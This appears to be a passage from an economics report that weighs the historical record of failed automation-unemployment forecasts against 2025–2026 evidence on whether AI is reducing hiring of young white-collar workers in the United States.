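Forecasts of job losses among office workers also proved wrong at the time. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner on the threat to "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" and other clerical skills. Computers took over much of that work. But Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* cites a study of 17 offices that had installed computers, where employment grew by an average of 7 per cent between 1953 and 1957 and fell in only four of them. The offices began handling information that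 had been too expensive to collect. The study covered only four years and firms that were growing, but the number of clerical workers nationwide nearly doubled between 1960 and 1980.

### Leontief and Rifkin

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, revived the warning when unemployment was rising again. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he noted that connecting a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand telephone operators thirty years earlier, but took only a few dozen by 1979. Americans had once responded to such labor savings by working fewer hours. The manufacturing week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and then stayed there. Without further cuts in working hours, Leontief thought, machines would cause involuntary unemployment.

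In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) wrote that people's role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased", but he set no date. He also argued that computers were taking on white-collar jobs, beginning with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones.

American unemployment had been higher at each successive peak of the business cycle since the late 1960s, and it passed 10 per cent in September 1982, the month Leontief's main article on the subject appeared. The trend then stopped, and Conversable Economist lists several later periods with rates of 5.5 per cent or lower. Leontief was more accurate about distribution. He expected the gains to go to some people and not others, and wage inequality has risen a great deal since.

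Jeremy Rifkin, a social critic, extended the argument to the whole world in *The End of Work* (1995). He wrote that "fewer and fewer workers" would be needed to produce the world's goods and services, and that machines potentially threatened more than 90 million jobs in an American labour force of 124 million. He reasoned that farming, manufacturing and services were all automating at once, so no sector could absorb the displaced workers. Yet the United States gained 12 million jobs in the next five years. He was right about factories, where American employment fell from 17.2 million in 1995 to 11.5 million in 2010, though Chinese competition caused some of the decline.

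### Occupations at risk, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. High risk meant a probability of computerisation above 70 per cent. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could do and said they were not forecasting how many jobs would disappear, but many newspapers left out that caveat.

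The US government's survey of employers shows what happened to some of the occupations in the first decade.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | US jobs in 2013 (millions) | US jobs in 2023 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
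| Drivers of heavy lorries | 79% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The second decade ends in 2033, so the estimate may yet prove partly right, but its method was flawed either way because it rated whole occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD using workers' own reports of their tasks. They found that most people in "high-risk" occupations also did things that were hard to automate, and the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent.

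Similar predictions followed about lorry drivers. In September 2016 the Los Angeles Times reported that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers within ten years. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, described a scenario in which up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million professional drivers in Europe and the United States would be redundant by 2030. The technology seemed close because a self-driving lorry had just delivered beer across Colorado. But the first regular driverless freight service on American public roads, between Dallas and Houston, did not begin until 2025. The number of heavy-lorry drivers in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2.1 million in 2024.

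Even a perfect self-driving lorry would not have removed 1.7 million jobs, because drivers also load, secure and inspect cargo, deal with customers and steer through crowded yards. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated in 2020 that automating motorway driving alone would threaten 300,000 to 400,000 long-distance jobs. That would still be a serious loss, and the forum's scenario has more than three years left.

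At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software soon matched radiologists at detecting particular conditions, such as pneumonia on chest X-rays, and American regulators had cleared hundreds of radiology programs by 2025.

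In *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology that year and that average pay was about 48 per cent higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. Studies found that radiologists spend well under half their working day reading images, and the number of scans has kept growing. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. If people had followed his advice, they would have missed a decade of rising pay, and patients would have waited longer for their scans.

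### Why the forecasts failed

The table compares American employment in the year of each broad forecast with employment at the forecast's deadline, or twenty years later if it had none. For Frey and Osborne's estimate, the table uses employment ten years later.

| Forecast | Compared with | People in work (millions) | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 65.8 → 99.3 | 5.5% → 7.1% | 56.1% → 59.2% |
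| Triple Revolution, 1964 | 1984 | 69.3 → 105.0 | 5.2% → 7.5% | 55.7% → 59.5% |
| Leontief, 1982 | 2002 | 99.5 → 136.5 | 9.7% → 5.8% | 57.8% → 62.7% |
| Rifkin, 1995 | 2015 | 124.9 → 148.8 | 5.6% → 5.3% | 62.9% → 59.3% |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 2023 | 143.9 → 161.0 | 7.4% → 3.6% | 58.6% → 60.3% |

Employment rose after every prediction, though much of the rise came from population growth. The last column is a fairer test because it shows the share of people with a job. That share fell only in Rifkin's row, mostly because of ageing and the 2008 recession. Among people aged 25 to 54, it rose from 79.7 per cent in 1995 to 80.7 per cent in 2023.

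Some forecasters, including Simon and the writers on driverless lorries, expected the technology too early. Muehlhauser places the height of over-optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

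Other forecasters were roughly right about the technology but assumed that a machine able to do one task could do the whole job. Hinton treated reading scans as the whole of a radiologist's job, and Heilbroner treated filing as the whole of a clerk's. Critics of Frey and Osborne found the same mistake in their estimate that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation.

The forecasters also underestimated demand. Cheaper cloth, cheaper office records and faster scans all increased demand for those products. Where demand for a product was nearly fixed, as with food, people spent the savings on something else. The Triple Revolution memorandum, Leontief and Rifkin looked at the sectors that were shrinking and could not identify the ones that would grow. Nobody could have listed the new jobs in advance, and Autor and colleagues estimate that by 2018 most Americans worked under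 job titles added since 1940.

A less noticed mistake is to treat a slump as a lasting trend. Keynes wrote in a depression, Wiener during or just after a recession, the Triple Revolution committee after two recessions, and Leontief during the worst unemployment since the 1930s. That explanation does not fit the current forecasts, because Amodei made his when American unemployment was just over 4 per cent.

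### What the pessimists got right

Handloom weavers are the classic case of workers whom machines ruined. British cotton weavers working at home earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, but only about six by the early 1830s. Their number stayed near 240,000 until around 1830, long after pay had collapsed, and then fell to about 40,000 by 1850. A count of weavers in 1825 would therefore not have shown the harm. Power looms had spread slowly, so weavers could keep working if they accepted less. Many were too old or too poor to start again, and factories often preferred to hire women and children.

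James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to telephone operators as AT&T switched one American city after another to dial telephones between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once. Ten years later, the former operators were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid jobs. Young women who came of age after the switch did as well as earlier ones had, because they became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. In American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition, the harm also fell on displaced workers rather than the next generation.

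Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, and estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Robots eliminated perhaps 400,000 jobs, mostly in the car-making regions of the Midwest, while the country as a whole gained about 27 million. In Germany, which installed far more robots for its size, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the lost factory ones. Those who lost out there were mainly young people who would otherwise have started in a factory.

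The automation commission of 1966 described workers who had already lost out in this way. Coal mining employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and the commission called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope". Cotton-picking machines pushed Black farm workers into northern cities just as unskilled factory work there was disappearing. The Triple Revolution committee was also right that unemployment figures miss people who stop looking for work. About 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, compared with about 89 per cent in recent years. Technology is only one of several likely causes of the decline.

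Handloom weavers made up about 4 per cent of British workers, and telephone operators about half of 1 per cent of American workers, so their losses could be severe and lasting without showing in national figures. By contrast, the white-collar workers in Korinek and colleagues' model make up 62 per cent of American employment.

The decline in farm employment is the only comparable case, and it was much slower. By Conversable Economist's figures, agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30 per cent to 2–3 per cent in about 50 years, or roughly half a percentage point a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 13 in every 100 workers lose white-collar jobs within three and a half years, which is more than seven times as fast. Much of the decline in farming happened when farmers' children chose other work, and that kind of change takes a generation.

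### Does the record count against the AI forecast?

Intelligent people have predicted mass technological unemployment many times, for reasons that seemed good, but it has never been more than temporary in any advanced economy. In the argument from history, these predictions are a reference class for the AI forecast, meaning a set of similar past cases that gives a starting estimate of the odds. Someone who knew only this record would give the next such prediction a low chance of coming true.

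The usual reply is that earlier machines always left people other kinds of work to move into. Engines replaced muscle, so farm workers moved to factories, where they used their hands and eyes. When machines took over much of that work, their children moved to offices and used their minds. If AI can do mental work too, workers will have no comparable alternative, or only the physical and personal work that AI does not yet do.

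An invented example shows how much the record should move someone who takes this reply seriously. Suppose a person gives a 50 per cent chance to the view that new jobs always replace lost ones, 25 per cent to the view that they do so until machines can do nearly everything, and 25 per cent to the view that rapid automation of many tasks is enough to cause mass unemployment. On the first two views, two centuries without mass unemployment were certain, while on the third they had only a one-in-five chance. After taking that history into account, the person should give the three views about 63, 31 and 6 per cent.

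The historical record nearly rules out the last view but doesn't change the relative odds of the first two, so the first is still twice as likely as the second. The record is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that a system which does half of a profession's tasks will eliminate nearly all of that profession's jobs. It provides little evidence about an economy in which machines can do every task, because no such economy has existed.

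The argument that AI is different because it is general has a poor record, since each generation of pessimists has believed the same of its own machines. Wiener said that machines would not distinguish between manual and white-collar labour. In 1963 the social scientist Donald Michael expected computers to disrupt work "from executives to menials" within ten to twenty years. A rebuttal in the New York Review of Books quoted the journalist Charles Silberman's finding that no major American industry yet had a single fully automated process. Leontief wrote in 1982 that machines were taking over the functions of "the human nervous system".

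Forecasts of when AI will arrive have also been unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 of them and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than amateurs. The most common forecast, whenever it was made, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. This is good reason to distrust a date based only on an expert's confidence.

Wiener and Simon were extrapolating from machines that could roll steel or prove simple theorems, and nobody could have tested those machines on an accountant's work. Researchers can now test AI systems on the actual tasks of lawyers and analysts, and the best systems succeed at many of them. The failure of earlier predictions should therefore have little influence on estimates of what AI can do, for which there is direct evidence. It should have more influence on estimates of what employers and customers will do next, where the pessimists made most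 of their other mistakes.

### What happened to the horses

Leontief's comparison is useful because horses, like workers, had a long record of surviving new machines, so someone judging by history in 1900 would have been confident about their future. According to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but total demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways then destroyed long-distance coaching. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because everything that travelled by train had to get to and from the station.

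Steam could not replace horses on farms. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes steam traction engines that weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. Horses had lost one task after another but gained new ones, and American farms added more animal power than steam power during the steam era.

The petrol engine was different because it could do nearly everything a horse did. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the number of these animals on US farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up as tractors improved, from about 3 per cent a year before 1940 to 6 per cent in the 1940s and 10 per cent in the 1950s. The decline was easy to miss at first. In 1915 a tractor maker assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and as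 late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

Farmers kept replacing horses with tractors even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time, which did not get cheaper. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, estimates that farm animals kept for work ate the produce of about 22 per cent of American harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. Farmers with tractors could use that land for something else.

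The history of horses is therefore a counterexample to the strong claim that some economic law guarantees work for anyone who has always had it. A long run of partial replacements, each followed by more demand, can end when a general substitute arrives, and early statistics may give little warning. This does not establish that AI is such a substitute for people. Horses supplied only pulling power, which a single kind of engine could also provide. People offer judgement, dexterity, company and accountability, and a system that matched them at most office tasks would still leave several of these to people.

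The comparison between horses and workers also fails after demand for them collapses. Farmers chose how many horses to breed and when to send the old ones to slaughter, so the number of horses fell along with the need for them. Nearly half of the horses that left American farms in 1956 became animal food. The number of people does not depend on what employers will pay. People also own property and buy most of what the economy produces, so output can grow without horses but not without customers, although a few rich customers might be enough.

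Leontief compared workers to horses replaced by machines, but he recognized that the most important difference was that people can reason and, in a democracy, vote. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979. He thought voters would demand a shorter working week and a larger share of the income from machines, and he used the comparison to argue for those policies. Farmers could replace horses without political trouble, but a society that no longer needed most of its workers would have to decide what to do about them.

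## Are young workers being hired less because of AI?

A firm that needs fewer workers can stop hiring long before it lays anyone off. German factories that installed robots, for example, mostly kept their staff but hired fewer young people. If AI has started to eliminate office jobs, people finishing their education should be affected first. In the United States, they have struggled to find office work for several years, but economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

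### The "Canaries" study

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its monthly records to compare workers of different ages and occupations. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

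Young workers in occupations exposed to AI might happen to work for firms that were struggling for other reasons, so the researchers compared groups within the same firm. If a bank freezes recruitment because of bad loans, it hires fewer junior analysts and fewer junior security guards, so comparing the two cancels out the freeze. Any remaining gap comes from something that affected the analysts more. On this measure, employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed by September 2025. The differences among older workers were small and not statistically significant.

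Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the study in August with data to June 2026. Their new headline figure, which comes from a simpler calculation, is that employment at ages 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Employment at these ages fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the others, and 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent, so the gap has widened.

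The within-firm estimate has become less reliable. After the researchers improved how they match ADP's job titles to occupations, it still pointed to a fall, but its precision varied with the firms they included. The 19 per cent figure does not control for firms' other problems, so the evidence that AI is responsible is weaker in this respect than it was in 2025, even though the gap is larger.

Nearly all of the gap comes from hiring. Hiring and departures have both slowed across the labour market since 2022. Departures slowed at least as much among young workers in jobs exposed to AI as among other young workers, but hiring slowed more for the exposed group. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares.

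Job losses also vary with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people bring to Claude and classifies each use as automation or augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, an automation score one standard deviation higher in an occupation went with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for people over 50. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment, and for workers in their forties it went with slightly faster growth. The data cover only one company's users, but the result was similar in Anthropic's March 2025 release and in three later ones combined. Interest rates or a general slump would not obviously produce this pattern.

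In these data, workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations most closely match the entry-level white-collar staff in Amodei's forecast. Their number has fallen by 11 per cent in three and a half years, whereas Amodei spoke of half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappearing within one to five years.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP's firms?

ADP's sample includes few very small firms and overrepresents occupations exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which runs to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in ADP's data but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The gap in the survey could easily be due to chance.

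The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in other jobs. The gap in the industries that use AI most is therefore probably real, but 19 per cent is too high an estimate for the whole country. Some of the jobs missing from ADP's firms may have moved to employers outside its sample.

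Government records of employers and their staff support the basic pattern. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau compared industries by state and found that employment at ages 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against a smaller workforce. A firm with 100 young staff that hires ten a quarter has the same hiring rate if it shrinks to 88 and hires about nine.

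### Fewer office jobs without more unemployment

If occupations exposed to AI have lost so many young workers, we might expect unemployment among recent graduates to have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

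They found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates, over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They also counted "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but have not searched recently enough to count as unemployed. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both this result and the fall in exposed employment can be true, because ADP's data count jobs in particular occupations and the survey counts people without any job. Suppose 100 new graduates want to write software each year. In one year, 90 get software jobs and 10 are still looking for work. A few years later, 70 get software jobs, 20 work in shops and 10 are still looking. Software jobs for new graduates have fallen by 22 per cent, but unemployment is 10 per cent in both years.

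ADP's own data show a similar pattern at a larger scale. The exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. Employment of this age group in those occupations then fell by 11 per cent, which reduced the group's total employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in less exposed occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that, leaving a net fall of 2 per cent.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, followed graduates through administrative records and scored each college major by how exposed its graduates' usual jobs were to AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least. For the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five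 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and first earnings fell by 13 per cent. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that usually hire these graduates, and the rest came from graduates moving into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail.

The five-point fall in employment is consistent with Fairlie and Wu's findings. If the affected majors produce about a tenth of all graduates, the fall would lower the employment rate of all new graduates by only half a point, too little to detect in a household survey.

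Fairlie and Wu's method could miss an effect for two other reasons. They compared 2026 with the previous four years, some of which would include the damage if AI had already reduced hiring in 2023. AI may also have affected their comparison groups. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop may leave one less job for somebody without a degree, which would raise unemployment in both groups. This spillover is probably small, because far more young people lack degrees than have lost a software career. Their findings are still good evidence that AI has not caused a jump in joblessness among graduates.

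### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report of November 2026, estimates the shortfall in jobs for office workers of all ages. It was published by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. That trend would give about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million, or about 4.5 per cent. The report defines white-collar work narrowly, covering about a fifth of American jobs, compared with 62 per cent in Korinek and colleagues' model.

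White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off"; firms did not hire them in the first place. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and close to its average elsewhere. For example, a share that averaged 30 in every 100 advertisements would have fallen to 28 or 29.

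The figure of 1.5 million depends on the choice of trend, and white-collar employment might not have kept growing at its earlier pace even without AI. The method includes a slowdown from any cause, and the researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The entry-level figures are better evidence about AI because they compare industries that use it with those that do not, but a fall of 3 to 8 per cent is small.

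### Testing the other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing only occupations that are alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table shows how far the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed among workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

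| Comparing occupations with similar… | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| (No adjustment) | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Amounts of remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Shares of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher rates caused most of the fall in entry-level employment. They are economists at Google, which sells AI, but much of their case can be checked. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI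 offered a business version of ChatGPT. Few firms could have reorganised so quickly around a product that still made frequent mistakes.

They also point out that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if it affects every age equally. In an occupation with the same number of workers at each age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring and no early departures would cut employment at ages 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would replace them. The older groups would stay the same size. The fall among young workers therefore does not prove that AI replaces beginners in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this effect would explain, and that the gap also appears in jobs that do not need a degree, which people enter at younger ages.

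Interest rates probably explain part of the early fall. Tucker estimates that they account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses in exposed industries by mid-2025. The table suggests that they explain almost nothing, but its measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software firms. The timing is better evidence that rates don't explain the whole employment gap, since the gap kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

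**Over-hiring after the pandemic.** Technology firms recruited heavily during the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that technology employment grew much faster than usual in the early 2020s and has weakened since. If firms had simply hired too many people, employment would fall back to its old level and then stop falling. In ADP's data, young workers in jobs exposed to AI gained about 13 points on others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss undid the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 are hard to explain by over-hiring. The gap is also about the same when computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded.

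The 1.5 million estimate is more open to this objection. White-collar employment was about 32.6 million in April 2023, while a trend rising by 1 per cent a year would have put it at about 32.3 million. If that trend is right, some of the later fall would be a correction, though employment has since fallen well below the trend.

From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. A start-up with $1 million in sales that spent $1 million on developers used to owe no tax on profits. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on the other $900,000. This made programmers more expensive to employ as hiring slowed. In July 2025 Congress restored the full deduction for research done in the United States, but the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent over the following year. The tax change also cannot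 explain the gap in occupations unrelated to software.

**Offshoring and remote work.** Employers that have learned to manage staff working from home may prefer experienced people, who need less supervision, or may find that the work can be done as easily in a cheaper country. In *The broken ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million matches between workers and employers and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* reports that by 2025 the share of new hires who were early in their careers was 8 to 11 per cent below its 2019 level in all four countries.

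When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work, but no sign that it was linked to AI.

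Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis on ADP's data, following the same method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They classify workers as junior by age, while Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the job, based on online profiles and advertisements. Occupations with high AI exposure also tend to have remote work, so small differences in the data can change which of the two appears responsible.

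Young people's employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that usually have to be done on site, such as bank teller, filing clerk and receptionist. Remote work and offshoring do not explain this well, so these jobs are a cleaner test of AI's effect. The test is still imperfect, because banks were closing branches and computers were replacing filing clerks long before ChatGPT.

Remote work may also have made junior work easier to hand to AI. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. If so, the studies are comparing how much two successive causes matter, and an office that gave its juniors' tasks to people elsewhere in 2021 might give them to AI in 2026.

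Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap. One interpretation is that something other than AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' jobs. Another is that a degree mostly teaches knowledge found in books and manuals, the kind AI handles best, so the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI. The true gap in ADP's firms probably lies between 9 and 18 points, and AI's share of it could be smaller still.

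### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Some of young workers' difficulty getting hired began too early for AI to have caused it. According to Employ America, an employment policy research group, recent graduates' advantage over other workers has been shrinking since the 2010s. In the summer of 2021, their employment rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of all workers. That gap shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the year after it, about twice as fast. On LinkedIn, graduates from the class of 2021 onwards were already entering AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Students whose courses covered more of what language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were simply replacing them.

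Hiring has also been weak where AI matters little. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) describes a marked slowdown in seasonal jobs for teenagers. EPI argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause of young graduates' problems, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees.

These objections are strong against the claim that AI caused the whole decline, but weaker against the claim that AI made it worse. A weak job market for all young people does not explain why those in occupations exposed to AI keep falling further behind. In an ordinary recession, graduates in well-paid fields lose less than others, but this time computer science and engineering graduates are among the worst affected.

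Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be more convincing, and the best such comparisons come from Denmark. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' use of AI to their pay and hours and found effects of almost exactly zero. Early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but not because of AI. The Danish data predate today's AI agents, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's. The result is strongest as evidence against the idea that the first chatbots transformed hiring within months. It provides little evidence about the widening gap in 2025 and 2026, when AI became good enough to do much of a junior's work.

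### What a missing first job does later

A graduate who starts in a shop instead of a software firm may catch up in pay. Americans who graduated into large recessions between 1974 and 2011 earned about 10 per cent less in their first year, but most of the effect faded within seven years. Orr and colleagues find a similar pattern for the majors most exposed to AI, where losses shrink as graduates gain experience but remain substantial. The records do not yet cover enough years to show whether the losses disappear.

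A poor start to a career can also have lasting effects. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute, which found that 52 per cent of graduates worked in jobs that did not need a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45 per cent did ten years later. Those careers began before generative AI, so the figures don't measure its effects. They suggest that many people who start in jobs below their qualifications are still in such jobs a decade later, though some of them would have struggled whatever their first job.

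The recession comparison is reassuring only if the jobs come back. After a recession, firms resume hiring, and people who missed a first job can compete for the next one. If AI has permanently taken over beginners' tasks, those jobs will not return, and graduates will need another way to acquire skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that experienced workers do better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned through practice. Lawyers and engineers usually learn these skills by doing routine work under supervision, the kind of work AI does best.

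Employers may not reverse a fall in junior hiring by themselves. A law firm that trains a junior bears the cost, but a rival can hire that person five years later. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave training to others, and if most do, experienced staff will become scarce in the 2030s. Their pay would then rise, which would reward the few who got a first job and might persuade firms to train beginners again. The shortage would not occur if AI could do the senior work by then.

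Students are already adjusting. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4 per cent in the year to spring 2026, more than three years after hiring turned down. Gioino also reports that about 42 per cent of bachelor's students in a Gallup survey had reconsidered their major because of AI. When AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, later groups of young women found other occupations and did as well as earlier groups had. Today's students could do the same by choosing nursing or construction, but those who graduated between 2023 and 2026 had mostly chosen their subjects before anyone could have warned them.

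## Employment, pay and layoffs across the economy so far

In November 2026 the American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent, slightly lower than in May 2025, when Amodei forecast a rate of 10 to 20 per cent. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. Hourly pay was 3.0 per cent higher than a year earlier, while prices had risen by about 3.7 per cent.

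The table compares figures from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) with figures for a year earlier from Calculated Risk's *November Employment Report* (2025), Roth Staffing, and WBHM's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November*. The 2025 employment-to-population ratio is calculated from the unemployment and participation rates.

| United States | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
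| Unemployment rate | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| Rise in average hourly pay over the year | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Unemployment fell by 0.6 percentage points over the year, yet the share of adults with a job fell too.

### Why unemployment fell while jobs disappeared

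In its monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes the job count and the unemployment rate from different surveys. One asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and the other asks households who is working or looking for work. Both surveys have sampling errors, and a change of 6,000 jobs is far too small to distinguish from zero. The Bureau also revises the job count as more employers reply, and has cut its figure for new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000.

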